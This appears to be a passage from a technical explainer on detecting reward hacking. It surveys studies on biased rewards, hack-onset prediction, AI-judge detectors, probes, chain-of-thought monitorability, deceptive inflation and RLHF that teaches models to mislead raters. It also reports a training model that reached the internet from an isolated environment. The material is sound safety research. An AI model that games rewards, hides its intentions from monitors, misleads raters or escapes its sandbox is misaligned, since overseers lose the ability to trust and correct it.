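$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.17, so the other failures, in which the arm usually achieves very little, make up most of the average. Robometer separates those from successes with an AUROC of about 0.91, which hides its weakness on the rest. It had recognised that the task was to open a drawer but not which drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

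The reason training increases both outcomes lies in how a policy redistributes probability. If training maximises reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy gives each possible attempt $\tau$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Wrong-drawer failures would therefore become more common even though they scored slightly lower than successes, because the many attempts in which the arm did almost nothing lowered the overall average.

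As a rough estimate, if every attempt scored exactly the average for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The actual figures after training were about 27% and 25%.

Stronger optimisation can eventually lower the success rate. If the highest-scoring attempts are on the wrong object, the policy shifts towards them and away from successes, which produces the same decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Luo and colleagues observed this on the drawer task with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns.

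### Checking before training, and a repair

The same reasoning gives a check that developers can run before any training:

1. Run the untrained policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

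On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the overall average. The second task was to place a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the right cube, and this failure is compared with successes instead.

Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted what would happen with three arrangements of the cubes. In one, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 and stacking the right cube scored 0.55, so they predicted trouble. Training then raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. They predicted no trouble in the other two, where decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. Altogether, the check gave the right answer in nine studies, seven of them with predictions made beforehand. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

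Several simple repairs failed. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also denied reward to successful attempts, because the arm often nudged the other drawers on its way.

Changing the images worked. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing has happened. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as the completion reward. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

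The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also addresses only one kind of mistake.

### Averages that hide a failing group

The 0.850 AUROC concealed a group of attempts that Robometer judged badly. A second measure can conceal a failing group in the same way if it is an average. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe a case outside reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent searched for better formulas to predict how much land burns in wildfires. It produced two candidates:

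| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal forest score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The original model predicted too much fire in regions that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions corrected this but could make them worse for the northern forests, which do burn. The candidate that lowered predictions most aggressively won on the global score by 0.0007, well within the noise, but its predictions for the northern forests were much worse.

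The global score barely moved because averaging shrinks the effect of a drop in one region. In an average over 20 equally weighted regions, a drop of 0.08 in one region lowers the average by only 0.004, and small improvements elsewhere can easily cancel that out. A reward that averages over many kinds of task can hide a failure on one of them in the same way.

A separate program, which used a language model to review each candidate's regional results, rejected the aggressive formula and accepted the gentler one. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent optimising the score should not make this decision. Their evidence that an outside reviewer helps is limited, since it comes mainly from one complete run. Even without that run, we know that an average can hide poor results in some groups, and breaking a score down by group takes little work once someone has decided which groups matter.

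### Predicting the onset of a known hack

If a program can count a particular hack, developers can also try to predict when it will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain reward hacking. If $H_t$ is the share of hacking rollouts at step $t$, then

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}$$

The study covered 325 training runs of two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. The runs used 33 recipes (combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings). How often a model hacked before training did not determine when hacking set in during training. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached that point sooner than models that hacked more, and runs with the same recipe could differ widely.

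Their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each problem, rather than training a language model. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities and then updates them. The researchers fit the update rule to real runs. The rule includes effects between problems, because a hack that earns reward on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

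The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the results of eight recipes for the larger one. They compared the predictions with real runs and tested how well five real runs of each recipe predicted the others.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

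Five runs are a small sample of a very variable process, which is probably why a simulator fitted to a different model could be more accurate. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, perhaps because no run reached onset before training ended. Without that recipe, their errors would rise to about 13% and 27%.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four problem orders, and in real training these orders delayed the onset of reward hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking begin earlier. Sampling more answers per problem did too, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce.

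All of this depends on a program that recognises the hack. In the main set of problems, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests that will evaluate the answer but doesn't show its code, so a model can write its own lenient version and earn full reward. The researchers knew about this loophole and wrote rules to detect it. For example, a model's version counts as a hack if it accepts a placeholder program that always returns zero. The second set had a different loophole and needed a different rule, which flags answers that pass every example in the prompt but fail all the other tests.

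If a policy found another exploit that also passed the real tests, these rules would label its answers correct. $H_t$ would stay low, and a simulator fitted to those labels would predict a healthy run. Luo and colleagues' check has the same limit. It can catch rewards that favour the wrong drawer because someone thought to label those failures. A reward that taught the arm to wrench the correct drawer off its runners would pass if the drawer opened far enough to count as a success.

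## AI judges that read the agent's behaviour

SimHack's labels come from rules that can count only hacks someone has already described. A language model that reads the rollouts may recognise an exploit that nobody wrote a rule for, because it has learned a lot about what people usually want.

### Inside or outside the run

An AI judge that compares rollouts with the written task counts as inside the run, because it works without people and has no information about the customer beyond the files. It could also reasonably be called outside judgement, because it learned what people want from text they wrote and, usually, from their ratings of its answers. When it flags a robot for sweeping packed orders onto the floor, it is applying opinions that people expressed earlier about other situations, which the run's own metrics don't contain.

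For finding bugs, though, it matters more that those opinions are about warehouses in general. Suppose 95 out of 100 warehouses want packed orders left alone. A judge that always flags the sweeping will be right for 95 customers and wrong for 5, however carefully it reads the rollouts. It can do better only with information about the particular customer.

A judge can sometimes get this information without anyone deliberately providing it. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to read real conversations and work out from users' reactions when a model has failed them, even if the users haven't noticed. These reactions are new evidence, from outside the run, of what the users wanted, but a judge can't get such evidence for a robot in a simulator because the robot has no users.

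### A judge with a known bias

To test a detector, researchers need runs in which they know what went wrong and when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to an AI judge.

CHERRL scores each answer twice. One judge grades it against a rubric, which gives the clean score $J_{\text{unbiased}}$. Another looks for one irrelevant feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

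$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. A good answer with a clean score of 0.8 and no bonus therefore loses to a poor one with a clean score of 0.4 and the bonus, which scores 0.9.

The four biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bias on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench contains medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), the policy never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the favoured feature by chance.

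The hacking made the model worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a separate test of this skill, the original model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct without a bias raised the score to 33.3, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, didn't show the problem. The self-praising model scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to score the model's new habits highly. If so, an AI judge can be a poor second measure even when it comes from outside the training run.

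### Defining the onset

CHERRL locates the onset of reward hacking with two signals. The reward gap $G(t)$ is the average difference between the biased and clean scores at step $t$. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that one answer in five receives it. Shortcut prevalence $M(t)$ is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the trick, according to pattern-matching rules written for each bias. After smoothing both signals over five steps, the researchers find the first step at which both reach their thresholds:

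$$\min\{t : \tilde{G}(t) \geq \Delta_{\text{gap}} \text{ and } \tilde{M}(t) \geq M_{\text{pct}}\}$$

They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%. They use the most common result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval around it. The prevalence thresholds are well below the 50% that SimHack uses, so they mark an earlier stage of hacking.

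The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues relate the differences to how often each trick accompanied good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the trick in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

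Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two datasets and took more than 450 steps to catch on. The three tricks with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 caught on by step 116. A likely explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't contribute to its success. The pattern comes from only six runs, and the trick with the highest ratio was not the first to catch on. If it holds more generally, policies learn to exploit a bias soonest when the favoured feature is common in good answers, where it is also least likely to look suspicious.

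Tricks that were easier to produce spread faster after onset. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. During training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the size of the bonus. The other tricks gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset.

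### A detector without the clean score

The same researchers then built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It receives each rollout's step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the clean score, the bonus, the pattern-matching rules or the reference onset. RHDA can read samples, calculate statistics, write Python programs and keep notes on its hypotheses.

In successful searches, RHDA first compares answers from early, middle and late in training and looks for a feature that has become more common. It then measures how often that feature appears at widely spaced steps and looks more closely at the region where it increases. In one VerInstruct run, the agent found that high-scoring answers mentioned empowerment increasingly often. It placed the onset at step 115, one step before the reference onset, although nobody had told it which words to look for.

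The table compares average predictions from the best version of RHDA with those of two other detectors, Claude Code and a fixed monitor. All three use the language model Qwen3.5-plus. Claude Code is a general-purpose programming agent, which the researchers connected to that model for this comparison. The fixed monitor has no tools. It reads three answers and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judges each step separately.

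| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
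| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 217 on three runs |

The format run accounts for 82 of RHDA's 120 steps of error. The format spread slowly in that run, and the prediction still fell within the reference interval. Measured from the nearest edge of each interval, the total error was 11 steps. Claude Code's larger error suggests that the search procedure matters as well as the model. Using Claude models instead didn't help, and their total errors were between 269 and 420 steps.

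The fixed monitor missed three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help, since it still missed three and its error on the others rose to 300 steps. When the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs, its predictions had a typical spread of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA. An RHDA search cost only about five cents, so the fixed monitor's lower price of about a third of a cent is little reason to prefer it.

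### What comparison over time reveals

Suppose 5% of early answers and 50% of late ones end with "feel free to ask". A judge that reads a single late answer has no reason to object to a polite closing line. If it read 100 answers from each period, it would find about 5 such endings in the early sample and 50 in the late one. The difference of 45 percentage points has a standard error of about 5.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

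The fixed monitor's samples are too small to show this kind of change. If a trick appears in 20% of answers, three randomly chosen answers will all lack it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Even when a sample contains the trick, the monitor can't compare that sample with earlier answers.

A judge that looks only at the start and end of training can also misdate when the hacking began. A development version of RHDA did this on the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words. It recognised the hacking but placed the onset at the final checkpoint, step 631, more than 500 steps late. The best version made similar mistakes on several runs when the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls.

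Comparing behaviour over time reveals changes, but successful training changes behaviour too, so RHDA has to use the rubric and the language model's general knowledge to judge which changes are faults. It can reasonably guess that ending with "feel free to ask" does little to improve medical advice. But that guess would be wrong for a clinic that wants the ending because its patients rarely ask follow-up questions.

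All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Locating the onset is easier than diagnosing the bug. In the HealthBench self-praise run, a version of RHDA with a different language model located the onset to within one step, but wrongly labelled the problem as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that label might repair the wrong part of the judge.

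CHERRL is also simpler than a real training run. Each run has one added bias, whereas an ordinary AI judge has many overlapping ones. The policy is also a small model whose tricks leave visible traces in the text. The reference onsets depend on the chosen thresholds and aren't ground truth. Five of the paper's authors checked 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from, and all five agreed on how visible the trick was in 85 of them.

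The judges and the best detector were all Qwen models, so they may share biases. This probably did little harm in CHERRL, because the researchers added the bias from outside. But if a judge favours long answers because of its training, a detector from the same family may favour them too, and may classify the growing length as improvement.

### Detectors trained on labelled hacks

Having a large language model read every rollout is expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller network of about 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks.

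Each attempt $\tau$ has three yes-or-no labels, $R(\tau)$, for whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack and whether the agent had been told to hack. The network $f$ turns each attempt into a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training moves the points until the distance between any two attempts matches how much their labels differ:

$$\|f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_j)\|_2 \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,\|R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)\|_1$$

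A rewarded hack by an agent told to hack has labels (1, 1, 1), and an honest success by an agent given no such instruction has labels (1, 0, 0). They differ in two labels, so their target distance is 4/3. An honest success by an agent told to hack has labels (1, 0, 1), which differ from the hack's in one label, so its target distance from the hack is 2/3. A simple classifier then learns which region of the sphere contains the hacks.

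On 690 attempts at tasks the network had not seen in training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947, close to the 0.951 of a language-model judge. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest attempts, the detector caught 83% of hacks, compared with 71% for the judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the detector costs about one ten-thousandth as much per attempt as the judge.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong when hacking is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts are hacks. The detector would flag about 83 of those and 495 honest rollouts, so only one alert in seven would be correct. If half the rollouts were hacks, about 94% of alerts would be correct. The detector would therefore be more useful for noticing a rise in hacking than for identifying the first few cases.

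The small network also relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left only the commands and their output, the share of hacks it caught fell from 83% to 9%. A network trained from scratch on attempts without reasoning caught 23%. The share caught by language-model judges in Terminal-Wrench's own tests fell less, from 62% to 44%, so the actions contain more evidence than the small network used.

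The training data may make hacks easier to detect than they would be in a real run. Every hack in the data came from an agent that had been told to hack, and another model had rewritten the agent's messages to remove explicit references to the instruction. Belenky and colleagues still found such references in 34% of the rewritten attempts and removed those attempts. A policy that discovers a loophole by itself may write differently. The detector also needs someone to label examples of hacking first, and it may miss exploits that don't resemble them.

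Another option is to examine the network's internal activity instead of its text. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. It built probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to detect the signal in real time.

### Measuring how much reasoning the reward requires

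*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces a test that doesn't depend on the model describing how it cheats. One of its examples is a mathematics problem whose ID number reveals the answer. A model can write what looks like an ordinary solution while taking the answer from the ID, and a monitor that reads the solution will find nothing wrong.

The test, called TRACE, measures how early in its reasoning a model has enough to earn the reward. It cuts the reasoning off at different points, gets an answer from each shortened version and scores those answers. It then plots the average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept and uses the area under the curve as its result. A large area means the model needed little of its reasoning to score well.

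For example, suppose a model's average reward is 0.1 with no reasoning, 0.2 with a quarter of it, 0.4 with half, 0.7 with three quarters and 0.9 with all of it. The area under this curve is 0.45. A model that has already found the answer in the ID might score 0.9 at every point, for an area of 0.9. Both models have the same final reward, so the usual reward curve wouldn't distinguish them.

In mathematics, TRACE improved detection by over 65% compared with the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model. In programming, it improved detection by over 30% compared with a 32-billion-parameter monitor. It also revealed loopholes during training that the researchers hadn't known about.

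TRACE needs neither labelled hacks nor a description of the intended objective, since it uses only the policy and the written reward. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the test assumes that an honest solution takes more reasoning than a hack. That assumption fails for easy problems, where a capable model may know the answer immediately, and for hacks that take as much work as the task itself. The throwing robot would be a difficult case because a throw may need as much planning as a careful delivery.

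### Reasoning that doesn't mention the hack

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best if the model writes down what it is trying to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that doesn't. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that a wrong reward can lead a model to leave out its intentions even when training never scores the reasoning.

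They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one on a correct reward and one on a wrong reward. The prompts were identical, so the monitor could not pass the test by spotting a clue in them. The study used three starting models and three tasks:

| Task | Correct reward favours | Wrong reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
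| Score two answers that people liked equally | Equal scores | A much higher score for the answer written by Gemini |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but failing others |

The models trained on wrong rewards hacked in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor based on GPT-5.6-Luna, which read the task and the reasoning to judge whether the model was pursuing the stated goal, flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts. On the word-limit task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted length. On the programming task, the reasoning was sometimes no more than a phrase such as "Output code".

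One of the study's scores multiplies two shares, the share of rollouts from models trained on the wrong reward that the monitor flags and the share from models trained on the correct reward that it does not flag. A perfect monitor would score 1, and flagging rollouts by coin toss would score 0.25. The average score was 0.17. A more capable monitor did only slightly better than a weaker one, and no better on the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the answers.

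The wrong rewards in this study are extreme, since they directly oppose the task. But Yan and Hewitt found that removing this opposition didn't make the models easier to monitor on average. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitoring score on that task fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Only one of the three models became easier to monitor. It listed many topics to cover, so the monitor could infer that the answer would be long.

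The monitor saw the reasoning but not the final answer. A program that counted the words in each answer would have caught every violation of the word limit. The results therefore support inspecting the answers as well as the reasoning, but they don't show that AI judges fail when they can see both.

### Working out what the reward favours

The first step in Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward actually favours, which they do without needing the correct reward. During training, they save several answers to each of 50 prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards. They then choose the five prompts whose rewards varied most and ask a language model to write eight possible descriptions of the reward. They add each description to the untrained model's prompts and keep the one that raises the model's reward the most.

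They then train again from the start. In half of the attempts at each prompt, they give the model the description, which leads it to mention the description in its reasoning. They update the model as if the description hadn't been there, so it learns to mention what the reward favours even without being told.

This raised the share of hacking rollouts that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%, and the average score from 0.17 to 0.59. On the programming task, for example, one model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The models still hacked in 79% of rollouts.

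The description may be more useful than the retrained model for finding objective bugs. According to the description, the reward on the programming task was effectively the reverse of the stated aim. Someone who compared this with the written task could see the bug and fix the reward instead of training another model to hack openly. An AI judge could make the same comparison, so this is a promising way to find breaches of stated requirements from inside the run.

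The comparison can produce false alarms when the monitor lacks the information that makes a reward correct. On the scoring task, the correct reward favoured equal scores because people had liked both answers equally. According to the inferred description, the reward favoured a tie regardless of quality, which sounds like a fault to anyone who doesn't know about those human ratings. When models trained on the correct reward repeated this description in their reasoning, the monitor flagged many of them because the prompts didn't include the ratings.

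### Monitoring real training runs

AI companies now use judges like these during training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated monitoring that look for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour, so that people can step in before an incident grows. AI reviewers first examine agents' reasoning and actions, and the system alerts people to the most serious cases, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

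When a monitor flags a rollout, OpenAI keeps it in training with its original reward, because a penalty could teach the model to hide its misconduct rather than stop it. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes how OpenAI accidentally broke a related rule by scoring the models' reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

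The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend manual review of training data alongside checks by AI agents. They also recommend adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Adjusting the graders changes what the reward favours without training the model on the monitor's assessment of its reasoning.

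During a run, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors raise flags at each training step. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company uses these figures when deciding whether to continue, change or pause training, and that the monitors may miss misbehaviour. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

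## What a human observer adds, and when the human is fooled too

Someone reviewing a flagged rollout can recognise behaviour that breaks a written instruction, notice a requirement nobody wrote down and, if they have the authority, decide what the system should do.

A sufficiently accurate AI judge could take over checking rollouts against written instructions, because the comparison doesn't depend on who makes it. It is harder to say whether a judge could also do the noticing and the deciding.

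### Noticing what nobody wrote down

People may be needed here because they often don't know what they want until they see something go wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that participants needed criteria to grade language model outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what those criteria were. It calls the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift". A warehouse manager, for example, may not think to require that a robot leave packed orders alone until it pushes some onto the floor. An AI judge reading the files before then would find no such requirement.

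Programs can still find some missing requirements by comparing rollouts. In *RubricCraft* (2026), AI agents make several independent attempts at a task, and the system looks for important differences that no rubric item covers. In its running example, one attempt uses a formula where another uses a constant, and comparing them reveals the gap in the rubric without anyone having to think of formulas beforehand.

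This comparison can't reveal a fault that every attempt shares, and it doesn't show which version is right. General knowledge might be enough to decide that for a spreadsheet, where a formula updates when its inputs change, but not for the two warehouse companies.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that language models, like domain experts and lay users, change their criteria when they see outputs. It raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. For example, someone who has just read ten rambling answers may add a rule about length that they would drop after reading ten short ones. So a model can propose missing requirements, but someone still has to decide which ones to keep.

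### Deciding what the system should do

Suppose the warehouse manager hasn't decided whether the robot may put packed orders on the floor during the Christmas rush. A model has no settled preference to discover, because the requirement doesn't exist until the manager decides. If two managers disagree, someone has to choose between them, and an AI judge could do that only if the company gave it the authority.

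The main objection is that a model can predict people's preferences. A model that had read the manager's emails might guess the manager's answer better than a new deputy could. This objection is strong for most everyday requirements, such as not setting fire to the building, and good predictions could greatly reduce the number of questions people must answer. But the emails contain information about this customer that the run's own files don't. Developers also need some of the manager's real answers to check the predictions' accuracy, and the manager can overrule a prediction.

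People's answers are not perfectly stable either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap described the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

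A model that predicts such answers is partly predicting the effects of the questionnaire. But these participants were judging unfamiliar text that they had no stake in, and a manager looking at orders on the floor would probably be harder to confuse. AI judges were not reliably more consistent. When Wu explicitly pressured models to abandon their choice, the median model did so on 91.4% of trials.

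### How many rollouts someone has to watch

Before people can recognise a fault, they have to see it. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of rollouts and someone watches $n$ of them at random, the probability of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of rollouts with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 50 viewings | Viewings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
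| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault that occurs in a fraction $p$ of rollouts, a viewer needs to watch about $3/p$ rollouts. Watching 50 rollouts without seeing a problem is weak reassurance, since the viewer would miss a fault that occurs in 5.8% of rollouts one time in twenty. These figures assume that the viewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the viewer recognises it only half the time, they need to watch 598 rollouts to have the same 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of them.

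A human observer can be much more likely to catch reward hacking by watching the rollouts with the highest reward, because a successful hack earns a high score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts contain a fault, and 30 of those are among the 100 with the highest reward. Someone who watches ten of the top 100, picked at random, has a better than 97% chance of seeing the fault, compared with under 10% for ten picked at random from the whole set.

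Watching the highest-scoring rollouts is a poor way to find faults that leave the reward unchanged or lower it. Sweeping orders off a table takes a robot time, so its highest-scoring rollouts may be the ones in which the table was already clear. Watching only those could be worse than watching rollouts chosen at random.

An observer can also watch the most unusual rollouts, such as those where the robot's path differs most from its average path. This can find a rare fault before training reinforces it, but it misses faults that have become common, such as sweeping the table in 90% of rollouts.

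In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. People compared pairs of short clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. The system selected the pairs for which the model's predictions were most uncertain. This uses people's time efficiently, but it can miss behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good with high confidence.

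A sensible reviewer would watch some high-scoring rollouts, some unusual ones and some random ones. Only the random ones give a direct estimate of how common a fault is.

### What the viewer cannot see

Watching more recordings doesn't help if every one hides the fault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The simulator held the exact positions that the evaluators had to judge by eye, so a program could have checked whether the hand touched the object.

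*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when training uses ratings from someone who sees only part of what an agent did. In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. Success earns another 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but it loses 6 points instead of 5 for a failure it hides.

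The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried and that it failed and hid the error. A hidden failure is really worth 1 − 6 = −5 points in total, but to the rater it looks like the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. If the installation works half the time, the average totals are:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
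|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on these ratings therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after the driver, which scores 1 point, but the rater estimates its score at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly scores −2.5 on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. The paper's term for this is overjustification.

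Correcting for the rater's limited view helps only sometimes. When the researchers gave the learning algorithm an exact description of a simulated rater's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The algorithm still failed on the example in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings can show only an average of the values of those two outcomes. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, further analysis of the same data can't separate them. Showing the rater the commands would separate them, because the rollout includes the command that suppresses errors.

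### Wrong answers that persuade people

People can also misjudge work even when they have all the information they need. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. RLHF usually trains a policy on a reward model that imitates people's ratings.

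In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the raters whether the model produced an output before or after training. The correct answers came from readers without a time limit in the first task and from full test suites in the second.

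| Training reward | Change in approval, points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of ratings for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

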